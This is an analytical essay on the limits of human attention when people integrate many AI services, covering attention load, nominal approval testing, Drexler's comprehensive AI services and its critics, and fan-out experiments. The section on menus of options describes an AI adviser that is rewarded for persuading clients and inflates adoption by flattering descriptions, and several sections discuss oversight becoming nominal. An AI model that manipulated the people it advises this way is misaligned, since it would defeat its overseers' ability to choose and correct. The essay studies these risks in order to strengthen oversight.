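# Human managers as integrators of AI services, and the limits of their attention

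## What a human integrator does, and why attention runs out

In human integration of AI services, many AI systems each do one limited task and a person combines their outputs. An AI service is an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time and then stops. For example, a translation service takes a text and returns it in another language. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI from such services instead of as a single system that pursues its own open-ended goals.

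Services need an integrator, a person or system that combines them. The computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that this has always been true of software services, which respond to a client's request and then return control to the client. The initiative stays with the integrator. Some proposals for safer AI reserve this role for a human, on the reasoning that people can control many limited tools more easily than one system with wide discretion. But a person has a fixed number of hours, and the services keep getting faster.

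### Dividing, reconciling, settling, answering

Integration consists of four jobs: dividing a goal into tasks, reconciling the results, settling the trade-offs between them, and taking responsibility for the whole. For example, the product manager of a small company about to launch a bicycle light might use separate AI services for design, legal review, pricing and advertising.

She starts by dividing the work among the services. The design service needs a size and a cost limit, the legal service needs a list of countries, and the advertising service needs to know what the light can do. Some of these facts won't exist until another service has finished its part, so she also has to choose the order in which they run.

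The next day she has four decent pieces of work that do not fit together. The design includes a new sealed casing, but the price is based on the cost of the old one. The advertising copy calls the light waterproof, but according to the legal review the company needs a test certificate before it can use that word. Any careful reader with all the documents could reconcile the price with the casing. But the documents alone can't settle whether to get the certificate. The test takes three weeks, while dropping the word loses the main selling point and probably forces a lower price, so the choice depends on how badly the company wants the light in shops before winter. If a light shorts out in the rain in November, customers will want a person who can explain why it went on sale. She can only do that honestly if she understood all the pieces, including the ones she did not make.

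Reconciling is easy to underrate, because each piece can pass every check that looks at it alone. In *Context as a Resource*, Tian, Hu and Du (2026) gave AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, pairs of programming tasks that touched the same parts of a program. In separate copies of the program, 90% of the pairs passed, but after the copies were merged only 33% did, averaged over three runs. Where the two tasks touched different parts, 80% passed after the merge. Each run had only ten conflicting pairs, and the first run came out at 10%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop this large is hard to put down to chance. An automatic trial merge, which tests the combination before accepting it, raised the 33% to 63%. Software can therefore do some of the reconciling, at least where somebody can write a test for the combined result, but no such test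 exists for whether a slogan suits a casing. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a collection of design patterns for such work, makes the more general claim that handing over a part gets it done faster but makes it fit the whole less well, and that a person then has to check it against the overall goal.

A service also keeps nothing once it stops. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that each new agent session "begins with no memory of what came before". If the manager asks for a fresh slogan in week three, the advertising service has no record of the legal objection from week one, so she has to remember it and pass it on. *DocuTeam* (2026) lists the chores this creates for people who work with several agents: repeatedly supplying context, deciding when each agent should take part, and redirecting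 the ones that drift.

This is changing somewhat. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes agents that persist between a user's messages, and shared task boards that survive a restart and that people can read. Such a board can store the legal objection, which saves the manager real work. But *The Agent Board* also makes clear that giving an agent its own persistent computer does not produce coordination. Someone still has to put the right things on the board, and it won't include the company's feelings about winter until the manager writes them down.

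### Attention load

In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, Herbert Simon identified attention as the scarce resource. The Conversable Economist blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the essay's main passages. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the resources a message uses are therefore its reader's time and attention. An advertising service can write forty slogans for a few cents, but the manager then spends twenty minutes reading them.

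Simon also argued that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A legal service that reads two hundred pages of regulations and returns half a page meets this criterion. The slogan service does not, even if its slogans are good, because it produces more information than it absorbs.

A simple ratio captures the integrator's position. Let n be the number of items that arrive in a day, c the hours she needs to understand one of them, and H the hours she has for this work. Then

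attention load = n × c / H

If a manager has six hours a day and each item takes half an hour, eight items a day give a load of 8 × 0.5 / 6, or about 0.67, and leave her two hours to spare. Thirty items a day give 30 × 0.5 / 6 = 2.5, so she would need two and a half working days to handle each day's arrivals.

Even at a load below 1, items can wait a long time, because they come in bunches and some take much longer than others. In the textbook queueing model with random arrivals and random reading times, the average wait before the manager starts on an item is about an hour at a load of 0.67 and nine and a half hours at 0.95.

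Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the same limit for institutions such as patent offices and courts: the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, since nobody has measured where the limit lies for a real institution. The paper's account of what takes up the time each submission needs may be more useful. A reviewer first has to work out whether a statement is a reported fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each calls for a different check. The reviewer then does the check and whatever the result requires, such as writing a reasoned rejection or changing a plan. Better models tend to reduce only the time spent checking, largely because people check less when errors are rare. Better models can also add to the work that follows the check, since more acceptable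 outputs mean more outputs to act on.

When the load is above 1, the manager can't give every item a full review as it arrives. She can let items queue, but if 30 arrive each day and she finishes 12, 90 are waiting by Friday evening, which is seven and a half days of reading. Delay can be useful, and Simon recalled his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", as a way to get time to find the flaw in an argument. She can skim, spending 12 minutes on each item instead of 30. She can sample, reading 12 properly and letting 18 through unread, which is reasonable if the items are much alike and a single bad one does little harm. She can delegate to colleagues, who then have to reconcile their readings, or to another AI system, whose verdicts somebody also has to be able to trust. She can also ask for fewer items.

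She can ask for fewer items because she hands out the tasks. A patent office cannot do this so easily, since anyone may file an application. For such cases Naito proposes a fixed cap on review time, say 100 hours a week, with unfinished work carried over. The cap makes the overload visible because the queue shows up in the figures. Reviewers usually skim instead, presumably because skimming needs no decision and leaves no record. Naito cites a study of patent examiners as evidence that skimming does damage. The study found that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the patents are less often valid. The applications predate the AI surge, so the finding concerns reduced review time in general.

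Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

### What interactions add

The ratio treats each item as separate, and the bicycle light shows that they often are not. In a paper that first appeared in 1933, Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, tried to count what a manager has to keep in mind as the number of subordinates grows. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone (two relationships), with Dick in Harry's presence and Harry in Dick's (two more), and has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick (another two). For n subordinates this comes to n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, and the total is

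n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

The formula gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five, and 222 for six. Graicunas concluded that, outside routine work, nobody should directly supervise more than five people, and most probably no more than four.

The real burden is much lighter than this, because the formula counts every relationship that could exist, and most of them don't matter on a given day. It also counts each group once for every member. Counting each group and each pair only once, as Graicunas also did, leaves 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six. The formula gives a passing remark between two colleagues the same weight as a direct order, because Graicunas saw no way to assign weights and preferred the most inclusive count. He also made an exception for subordinates whose work is unconnected. A British divisional general in the First World War had six people reporting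 directly to him, but three of them commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Much of the count also concerns how people behave in each other's company, which has no obvious counterpart among AI services that never meet.

Any two outputs might conflict, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of outputs. Four outputs make 6 pairs, and twelve make 66. Suppose the manager needs five minutes to check one pair for conflicts. Twelve items at half an hour each fill her six hours exactly, a load of 1. Checking the 66 pairs adds five and a half hours, which raises the load above 1.9 with no new items. If the twelve items have nothing to do with each other, the pairs add no time. So dividing the goal into tasks that have little to do with each other saves more attention than reading faster does. Interactions between tasks are also one reason that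 fan-out, the number of machines or agents one person can keep usefully busy at once, has no single value.

### Why faster services fill the day

The pressure on the integrator comes from the speed of everything else, and the reasoning behind this goes back to computer design. Amdahl (1967) looked at proposals to get faster computers by connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production work were housekeeping, moving and organising data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Extra processors would not speed them up. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed goes to waste unless the sequential part gets faster by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, but others later wrote the idea as a formula, now known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

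1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose that AI services take over 90% of a job and do it 100 times faster, while the remaining 10%, the integration, stays human. Then the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. A job of 100 hours now takes 10.9, and 10 of those hours, about 92%, belong to the integrator. If the services became infinitely fast the job would still take 10 hours.

The speedup is much smaller when the services cover a smaller share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives an example where writing the candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.235. The paper also explains where the formula misleads. Real work does not run strictly in sequence, so checking can overlap with writing and shorten the total. But a faster generator gains nothing if its output was already waiting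 for a reviewer, as it is for a manager with a load of 2.5. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents of different sizes, and the speedups stayed below the limit from Amdahl's law even on tasks that split up cleanly.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to the human part itself. The model splits human effort into specifying, verifying, correcting and decomposing, and assumes that some fraction of the decisions in any task is new enough that an agent cannot guess what the person wants. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task, even though a better agent lowers the effort per decision (from 0.84 to 0.36 units in one pair of simulations). Liang says that much of this follows directly from the assumptions. They fail where a machine can check the output, as with a formal proof, where one high-level instruction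 settles many later decisions, or where an agent learns the person's wishes as it goes. The case that human integration can scale depends on at least one of these exceptions, and the first is already common in programming and mathematics.

People usually respond to a ninefold speedup by taking on more work. Before the services arrived, a person working alone on 100-hour jobs spent 10% of a 40-hour week integrating. If the services now run in the background, the same person can finish four jobs a week, and the 10 hours of integration each one needs fill all 40 hours. A fifth job takes the load above 1. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that whole economies face this limit. The cost of producing work with AI falls with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and hardly falls. At some point, they also argue, an individual firm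 profits from releasing work that nobody has verified, while others bear part of the risk. The model is theoretical, but the incentive it describes seems plausible.

### Testing for nominal approval

A firm in that position usually keeps the review, but the approvals no longer mean anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene among the failures that organisations should expect.

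Nominal approval is approval that the reviewer would have given whether the work was sound or faulty. Because this definition doesn't depend on how tired or conscientious the reviewer is, it can be tested. The test is to plant known faults among the ordinary items, without telling the reviewer which they are, and compare how often the reviewer approves faulty and sound items. If the two rates are the same, the review isn't separating faulty work from sound work.

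Suppose 1,000 items arrive, 50 of them faulty, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the faulty ones. Five faults are caught and 45 pass. How bad this is depends partly on the other 950 items:

| Reviewer | Faulty items approved (of 50) | Sound items approved (of 950) | Faults among approved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% of everything | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |
| Rejects 10% of faulty items, no sound ones | 45 | 950 | 4.5% |
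| Rejects 90% of faulty items, 2% of sound ones | 5 | 931 | 0.5% |

The reviewer in the top row rejected 100 items, but the approved items have the same share of faults as the incoming ones. A rejection rate alone is therefore not evidence of scrutiny. In the middle row, the approvals carry a little information, so approval can be nominal to different degrees.

Naito writes the number of missed faults as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume, p the share of faulty items and d the chance of catching a fault. Here that is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 45. The institution sees only the 5 faults (Vpd) it catches, so a manager who looks at the record could easily conclude that the services hardly ever fail. If the volume doubles and nothing else changes, the institution misses 90 faults and catches 10.

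The test can mislead if the planted faults don't resemble real ones, or if reviewers suspect a test, since they will probably read more carefully for a while. A small test is also weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches a quarter of all faults will still miss ten planted ones in a row about one time in eighteen. Naito recommends repeating such audits and keeping the daily workload below the point where the error rate starts to climb, which an organisation has to find first.

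## Drexler's proposal: human guidance over a world of AI services

In his 2019 report, Drexler expects developers to automate AI research piece by piece until AI services can do almost any job, including building new services. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. In his favourite example, a system that translates chemistry textbooks may need to know a great deal of chemistry, but that knowledge does not give it any aim beyond translating the book. People still set the goals, so Drexler has to explain how they can keep doing so as the services they direct speed up. His arguments are more convincing for some kinds of work than for others.

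### Outside the research loop

Drexler argues that a lab could automate its basic AI research completely and still keep the human roles that may matter for safety. Competition may push people out of the research process early, since a lab that waits for human decisions falls behind one that doesn't, but he distinguishes participating in the process from guiding and monitoring it. A person participates by acting inside the process, which may then have to wait for her. She guides it by setting objectives and assessing results, for example by looking at how well a new component performs in applications. She monitors it by watching where information and resources go and what the delivered components can do, so that she can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance enters the research loop as feedback, and monitoring interrupts it only when there is a reason to.

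This removes the waiting but doesn't reduce the attention required. Suppose an automated lab completes one research cycle an hour, and the person who monitors it needs two hours to understand each one. In a six-hour workday, she can understand only 3 of the 24 cycles the lab completes that day.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the other 21 cycles. Drexler's argument relies on separating basic technology from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools, which need not affect anyone outside the lab until somebody builds an application with them. Until then, a flaw can go unreviewed without doing harm. He explicitly excludes applications that act on the world from this argument, and expects many of them to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement.

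That exclusion covers nearly everything a firm would want an integrator for. The bicycle light from the previous section is an application, and its product manager can't guide the launch from outside because it can't go ahead until she decides on the waterproof certificate. In Drexler's terms, reconciling the pieces and settling the trade-offs between them is participation. His argument shows that a research programme doesn't need a person at every step, but not whether the product manager can keep up.

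The boundary has also become harder to draw. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, still accepts much of it but objects that it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A lab's newest foundation model can also be the coding agent that edits the lab's own software the same week. The product of the loop then acts on at least one part of the world before anyone has decided to release it.

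### Deciding when to ask a person

For applications, Drexler proposes ways to use human attention sparingly. The main one is a predictive model of human approval, which takes a description of an action or event and predicts what people would think of it. He suggests training it on material in which people judge one another (news, court records, advice columns, sitcoms) and then inviting the public to fool it with difficult cases. In a 2018 talk, he said the model should predict whether people would care about the action or event at all and, if so, whether most would think it good, most would think it bad, or opinion would be strongly mixed.

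Based on these answers, the system should consult a human adviser when it predicts that people will care but can't predict whether they would approve. In the manager's launch, nobody cares about the typeface on the carton, so the services pick one. People care about a battery warning and everyone would approve of it, so the services include it by default. People also care about copying a rival's photographs, but nearly everyone would object, so the services drop the idea without asking. Giving up the word "waterproof" to reach the shops before winter also matters, but sensible people would disagree about it, so the services ask the manager.

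If 30 items arrive in a day and the approval model settles 24 of them, she has six left at half an hour each, and her attention load falls from 2.5 to 0.5. But she doesn't see the items the model clears, so if one in fifty of them needed her, she would miss about ten a month. Checking two of the cleared items each day would raise her load only to 0.67. But that is a twelfth of them, so she would probably catch fewer than one of the ten.

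Drexler acknowledges two other limits. Predicting whether people would approve of an event differs from predicting the event, so a good approval model can flag a bad plan that is described accurately but miss a side effect that nobody foresaw. For example, it would miss a price based on last month's casing, because nothing in the price looks objectionable. He also writes that the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. The filter therefore seems likely to work best on routine items, leaving the hard trade-offs to the integrator. That would still help, since routine items take up most of the integrator's day.

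Each human answer can also help train the system. Where a developer runs many copies of a service, one person's correction improves all of them, and the effort of giving it is spread over every user. This is a version of the exception that Liang allowed for agents that learn a person's wishes. It works for questions that recur, such as those about battery warnings, but the question of how badly this company wants this light in shops this November will probably not come up again.

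Drexler's other main tool is AI criticism. If AI systems can write elaborate plans, comparable systems can look for faults in those plans, monitor the work, and warn someone or intervene. In engineering design, he would have AI systems ask clients what they want, explain the options, and report possible failures to users and regulators. He calls human oversight of design a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing for them, but says it is not enough, since people can get what they think they want and be worse off.

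In biomedical research, AI systems would describe each proposal by its expected consequences for people, and models of human concern would pick out the parts that deserve human review. Drexler treats oversight as part of the task because law and institutional rules already require it for investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. This is a stronger argument for oversight than efficiency, because a hospital can't gain an advantage by dropping a legally required review, although the law can't make the reviewer read carefully.

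By Simon's criterion from the previous section, a critic that reports every conceivable risk adds to the manager's load. Drexler asks for a "thorough exploration" of risks but also wants to focus scarce attention, and these aims are in tension. He doesn't estimate how many hours his proposal would save.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

In the chapter most relevant to integrators, Drexler asks whether competition will force people to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems. He first concedes that where AI systems decide better than people, considering both speed and quality, competition will push people to let the systems decide. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, for example, waiting for a human means losing. He calls such decisions tactical.

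Drexler argues that strategic decisions differ because quality matters more than speed, the stakes are higher, and the criteria may be unclear. A strategy can also be chosen slowly and still allow a fast response. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. His central point is that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a decision maker can get nearly all the benefit of the AI's judgement and still make the choice.

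Drexler thinks that surprises needing a superhumanly fast change of strategy will be rare where leaders already have superb advice. If one comes, the decision maker can scan a menu of presumably excellent options and "make a quick, gut choice", or rely on a strategy they approved in advance that allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. He also argues that handing AI higher and higher decisions brings growing risk for shrinking benefit, so senior people will choose to keep their authority. In the 2018 talk he said that top decision makers won't want to give up their power and don't want a system guessing what they want.

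This account is fairly persuasive for presidents and generals, but most integration falls between tactical decisions, in Drexler's sense, and grand strategy. The question about the certificate can wait a day, which would be plenty of time if it were the only one. But eleven others arrive the same day, for the reason Amdahl's law gives, and each holds up services that could otherwise be working. Drexler considers the pressure that comes from the urgency of single decisions, while an integrator's pressure comes mostly from the number of decisions. Offering her a menu each time doesn't reduce that pressure unless choosing from a menu takes much less time than integrating. Choosing does take less time, because she leaves out some of the work.

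### What the menu settles

Someone or something has to decide what goes on the menu. Drexler sees the danger that an adviser will slant it, and his remedy is a neat one. Let V be the value of a plan if the client adopts it and p the chance that she does, and suppose nothing happens otherwise. Developers who optimise an adviser for results are in effect rewarding it for

p × V

and it can raise this by raising p, which means by persuading. If a plan is worth €100,000 and the client has a 40% chance of adopting it, the expected result is €40,000. A flattering description that lifts the chance to 80% doubles the result without improving the plan. Drexler would score the adviser on V alone, the outcome on condition that the client accepts. Flattery then earns nothing, as both descriptions score €100,000.

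The remedy removes the reward for manipulating the client, but only if someone adopts it, and Drexler expects that competition will often favour the opposite approach. If developers succeed by selling advice that people like, appealing advisers will outcompete accurate ones, much as false news stories can draw more attention than true ones.

Even honest advice leaves people with the problem of choosing among plans. Drexler suggests judging options by Pareto criteria, because people's preferences may not reduce to one consistent scale. A plan stays on the list unless another plan is at least as good in every respect and better in one. This avoids having the AI system weigh lives against money, but it can leave a very long list. In a simple model where 1,000 plans score randomly and independently on each criterion, about 7 survive on average with two criteria and about 157 with five. More survive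 if the criteria conflict, as cost and quality usually do. A manager short of time can't read 157 plans, so the list has to be cut to five or so by some method other than the Pareto rule.

Most of the narrowing happens before the person chooses. Going from 1,000 plans to one takes about ten halvings. Cutting the 1,000 to a menu of five accounts for nearly eight of them, and the person's choice among the five accounts for a little over two.

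By the test for nominal approval, someone who picks among the five plans by gut feeling gives only nominal approval as far as soundness goes. If one plan were faulty but described as attractively as the others, she would pick it about one time in five, as often as she would pick a sound plan in its place. Whether the plan she picks is sound therefore depends entirely on how well the AI systems filtered the list.

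Human guidance can be partly real even when the human decides quickly. In the talk, Drexler imagined a commander who asks for options that differ in their effects on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. A commander who takes ten seconds to pick the plan with the fewest civilian deaths has expressed a real priority, and one with other priorities would have picked another plan. So a quick choice can settle a trade-off if the figures for each plan are right. But AI systems did the rest of the integration, dividing the work and reconciling the results, so the commander can answer for the priority but not for the figures.

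### Whether competition removes the integrator

If AI services offer options as good as Drexler hopes, the person choosing among them adds little. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019) that firms would have no reason to keep a chief executive who couldn't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another carried it out. They would combine their narrow systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models.

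Drexler wrote that senior people will keep their authority unless someone forcibly dislodges them, perhaps because they have lost the trust of more powerful people. A board can overrule a chief executive, who can overrule a product manager. An owner may well insist on making the final choice but still decide that the firm no longer needs the person who used to integrate the work. Drexler's argument is therefore generally weaker for people whom many others can overrule, and most integrators are employees.

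Ngo also doubted that work divides as cleanly as the services model needs. To write his comments, he had to keep a whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He objected to requiring people to specify a system's parts, or even understand how they connect, though not to the system having parts. He thought developers would get better results by letting a system learn its own internal structure. If he is right, an integrator who insists on pieces she can understand will get worse performance. He accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system surpassed humans at nearly everything.

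Ngo also worried about the software that might replace the human manager. A service that combines other services for any new task needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to follow a plan to the end. That makes it much less bounded than a translation service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their actual disagreement is about how much performance would be lost.

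The economic case for letting AI systems act predates Drexler's report. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems built only to advise tend to turn into systems that act. One of its examples is share trading, where people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice about what to buy for a few microseconds. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) replies that a trading system can act at full speed and still have goals that concern only patterns in numbers, or only the next number it outputs, while a separate process improves it. This seems right about trading, which Drexler had already assigned to machines as a tactical matter. The need for speed is a reason to take people out of each trade, but a much weaker reason to let the same system decide what business the firm should be in.

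Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He pictured a service that studies past attempts to make paperclips and gives its plans to a person, who reviews them and makes paperclips 10% more effectively. An agent acting for itself might do far better, so he expected pressure to build one eventually, and he admitted he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He also suspected that some thinking depends on choosing what to look at next (which book to read, whose advice to seek), and that a system free to choose might at some point outperform one that isn't. Drexler would answer the first point by saying that the same capability is available as advice. That answer holds when the person's review takes little time compared with the work, but less well when the work takes minutes and the review takes an hour.

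Alexander also passed on a concern from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profit, than vague ones, such as giving a site's users something of real value. A menu of plans drawn up by such services would describe each plan's measurable effects well and its other effects badly. The integrator is supposed to account for those other effects, but choosing by gut gives her the least time to do so.

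It is less clear how soon this pressure will take effect. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the loop in AI research, because the first to automate it may gain a decisive advantage. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns against citing "competitive pressures" to dismiss the obstacles elsewhere, since court cases, compliance, old software and reluctant customers all slow adoption. Both can be true, because Technologik's obstacles delay the arrival of AI services but give a firm no particular reason to keep a human integrator afterwards, except where a law requires one.

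### The human role in Drexler's later writing

Drexler has since granted, in *AI Prospects*, that competitive dynamics constrain near-term choices. His later essays also define roles more precisely. In his open agency model, generative models write many competing plans on request, varied AI critics help select among them, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in steps, with schedules and budgets. Most of the plans are discarded. He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection, which matters for human attention because it shifts some of the work of understanding a plan from the reader to the system that wrote it. The roles are separate, but he allows that one large model could fill any or all of them.

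*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler 2025) makes the human part explicit by setting out four roles. AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from competing AI critics, specialised agents execute the chosen plan, and other AI systems check budgets, milestones and legal compliance and report back to people. Of the four jobs of integration, this leaves people with the trade-offs and moves most of the dividing and reconciling to AI systems.

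In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) expects AI to take over work that used to need engineers: choosing which specialist system to call, carrying context from one to the next and managing the workflow. He describes the result as "humans conducting while AI systems perform". He reasons that the computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, so the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would train a hundred models with 50 billion each. Together the hundred could hold far more specialised knowledge, but somebody has to coordinate them. A hundred specialists make 4,950 pairs, and at the five minutes per pair assumed for the bicycle light, a person would need more than 400 hours to check them all for conflicts once.

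In the same essay, Drexler moves some way towards Ngo's position. He expects AI-designed structures to replace workflows that people designed, and models to exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. He maintains that the specialised components will stay comprehensible even when their combined abilities exceed anyone's understanding. But an integrator can already inspect the legal review and the price list one at a time, and her job concerns the combination.

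Drexler also describes a risk similar to Ngo's overseer: a model that specialises in orchestration and directs enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. He would limit this risk by filtering what the model learns in training, giving it access only to selected outside resources, and monitoring how it coordinates other models. These measures would restrict what the orchestrator can do, but it would still do the integrating instead of a person.

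In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 of his articles, Drexler answers the objection that no one will understand the whole by pointing to existing institutions. He writes that no single person understands everything about a spacecraft, yet spacecraft still reach the Moon, because authority, delegation, accountability and review make up for what each person doesn't know. The comparison is good, but a space agency spreads the attention over thousands of people, in layers of managers and engineers who each understand one level well enough to object. If AI systems fill most of those layers, the people at the top get the same short menu of options as before, with far fewer colleagues below them who could tell them that something is missing from it.

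Drexler's own working methods show both sides of this on a small scale. For the synthesis, he had Claude find and summarise the common core of the 27 articles, then steered the revisions and edited the result. He had written all 27 articles, so he was well placed to judge the summary. In a footnote to *Orchestrating Intelligence* on how companies are adopting orchestration, he reproduced word for word an AI summary of a research report covering more than a hundred sources. He admitted that he had not verified the summary and told readers not to cite its figures, but justified including it on the grounds that noisy signals can still be informative when they all point the same way. He had Claude write that disclosure too, and noted afterwards that it had left out his laziness, which was one of the reasons he gave it.

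## One operator, many vehicles: experiments on how much a person can supervise

Robotics researchers began measuring a simpler version of the integrator's problem in the early 2000s, long before Drexler's report. A robot that can work alone for a while leaves its operator with free time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) noted a trend towards using that time to operate more robots. They wanted to know the operator's fan-out, or how many robots she could keep busy.

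### Deriving fan-out

The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to get it working acceptably again. So one robot takes up this share of her time:

IT / (IT + NT)

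If all the robots are alike, she can run as many as it takes for these shares to add up to 1:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot drives for 12 minutes before it gets stuck, and an operator takes 3 minutes to free it. The robot takes up a fifth of her time, so her fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. While she frees one robot, the other four are driving. With five robots, her attention load is 1.

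The formula suggests building robots that run longer on their own or need less help, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that longer runs don't always save attention. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could take more time than the operator saved.

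They divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. They think working out the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become, because the operator has to do it again at every switch. Software that picks the next robot spares her the choosing, but it can slow the next step because she doesn't know why it picked that robot. It may also keep sending her back to a robot with a broken wheel that she should abandon.

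Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. The first paid volunteers didn't try very hard, so Olsen and Wood ran races with cash prizes, eight people at a time, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The average number of robots moving at once was 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 with robots that planned a path around them. With fewer obstacles, the last figure rose to 9.1. With a lower screen resolution, which forced people to scroll, it fell from 5.1 to 4.0. So fan-out depends on the machine, the terrain and the display as well as the person.

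Olsen and Wood calculated the effort per robot from their other measurements. In the first two tests it was about the same for all three kinds of robot, as the formula predicts. But when the bouncing robots were slower and could be left alone longer, people ran more of them at once (4.4 instead of 1.6), and the effort per robot rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 units. Olsen and Wood attribute the rise to monitoring and switching. An estimate of interaction time from someone running two robots will therefore probably be too low for someone running eight.

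Trust also affects neglect time. It was much longer when measured by leaving a robot alone in a maze than in actual use, because people stepped in early or gave the robot only short tasks they were sure it could manage.

### Waiting time

In the warehouse example, a robot that gets stuck gets help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help together, one of them has to queue. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs her. They added both delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

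fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each warehouse robot waits 3 minutes on average before the operator gets to it, her fan-out falls from 5 to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline with software that flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. For the other three, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

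Waiting caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of queueing and 82 seconds of dealing with a drone. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all the delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others.

The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, so in these cases the operator had time to attend to the drones but didn't know they needed attention. Attention load doesn't capture this because it measures only hours. An integrator with a load of 0.6 can still leave a faulty piece of work unnoticed for a day.

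The software that suggested schedule changes did badly in the busier session. The operators who had it kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones, and saw their queues grow. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but it is plausible that a helpful tool could fail this way, by giving operators another task in spare moments when they might have looked around.

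### Sixteen missiles and a hundred robots

In an earlier experiment, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect missiles already in flight to urgent new targets while also doing secondary tasks. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 of them. With 16, three measures of performance and the operators' awareness of the situation all got significantly worse. The results also suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. This fits older simulations of air traffic control, in which delays rose rapidly when controllers were busy between 65% and 75% of the time.

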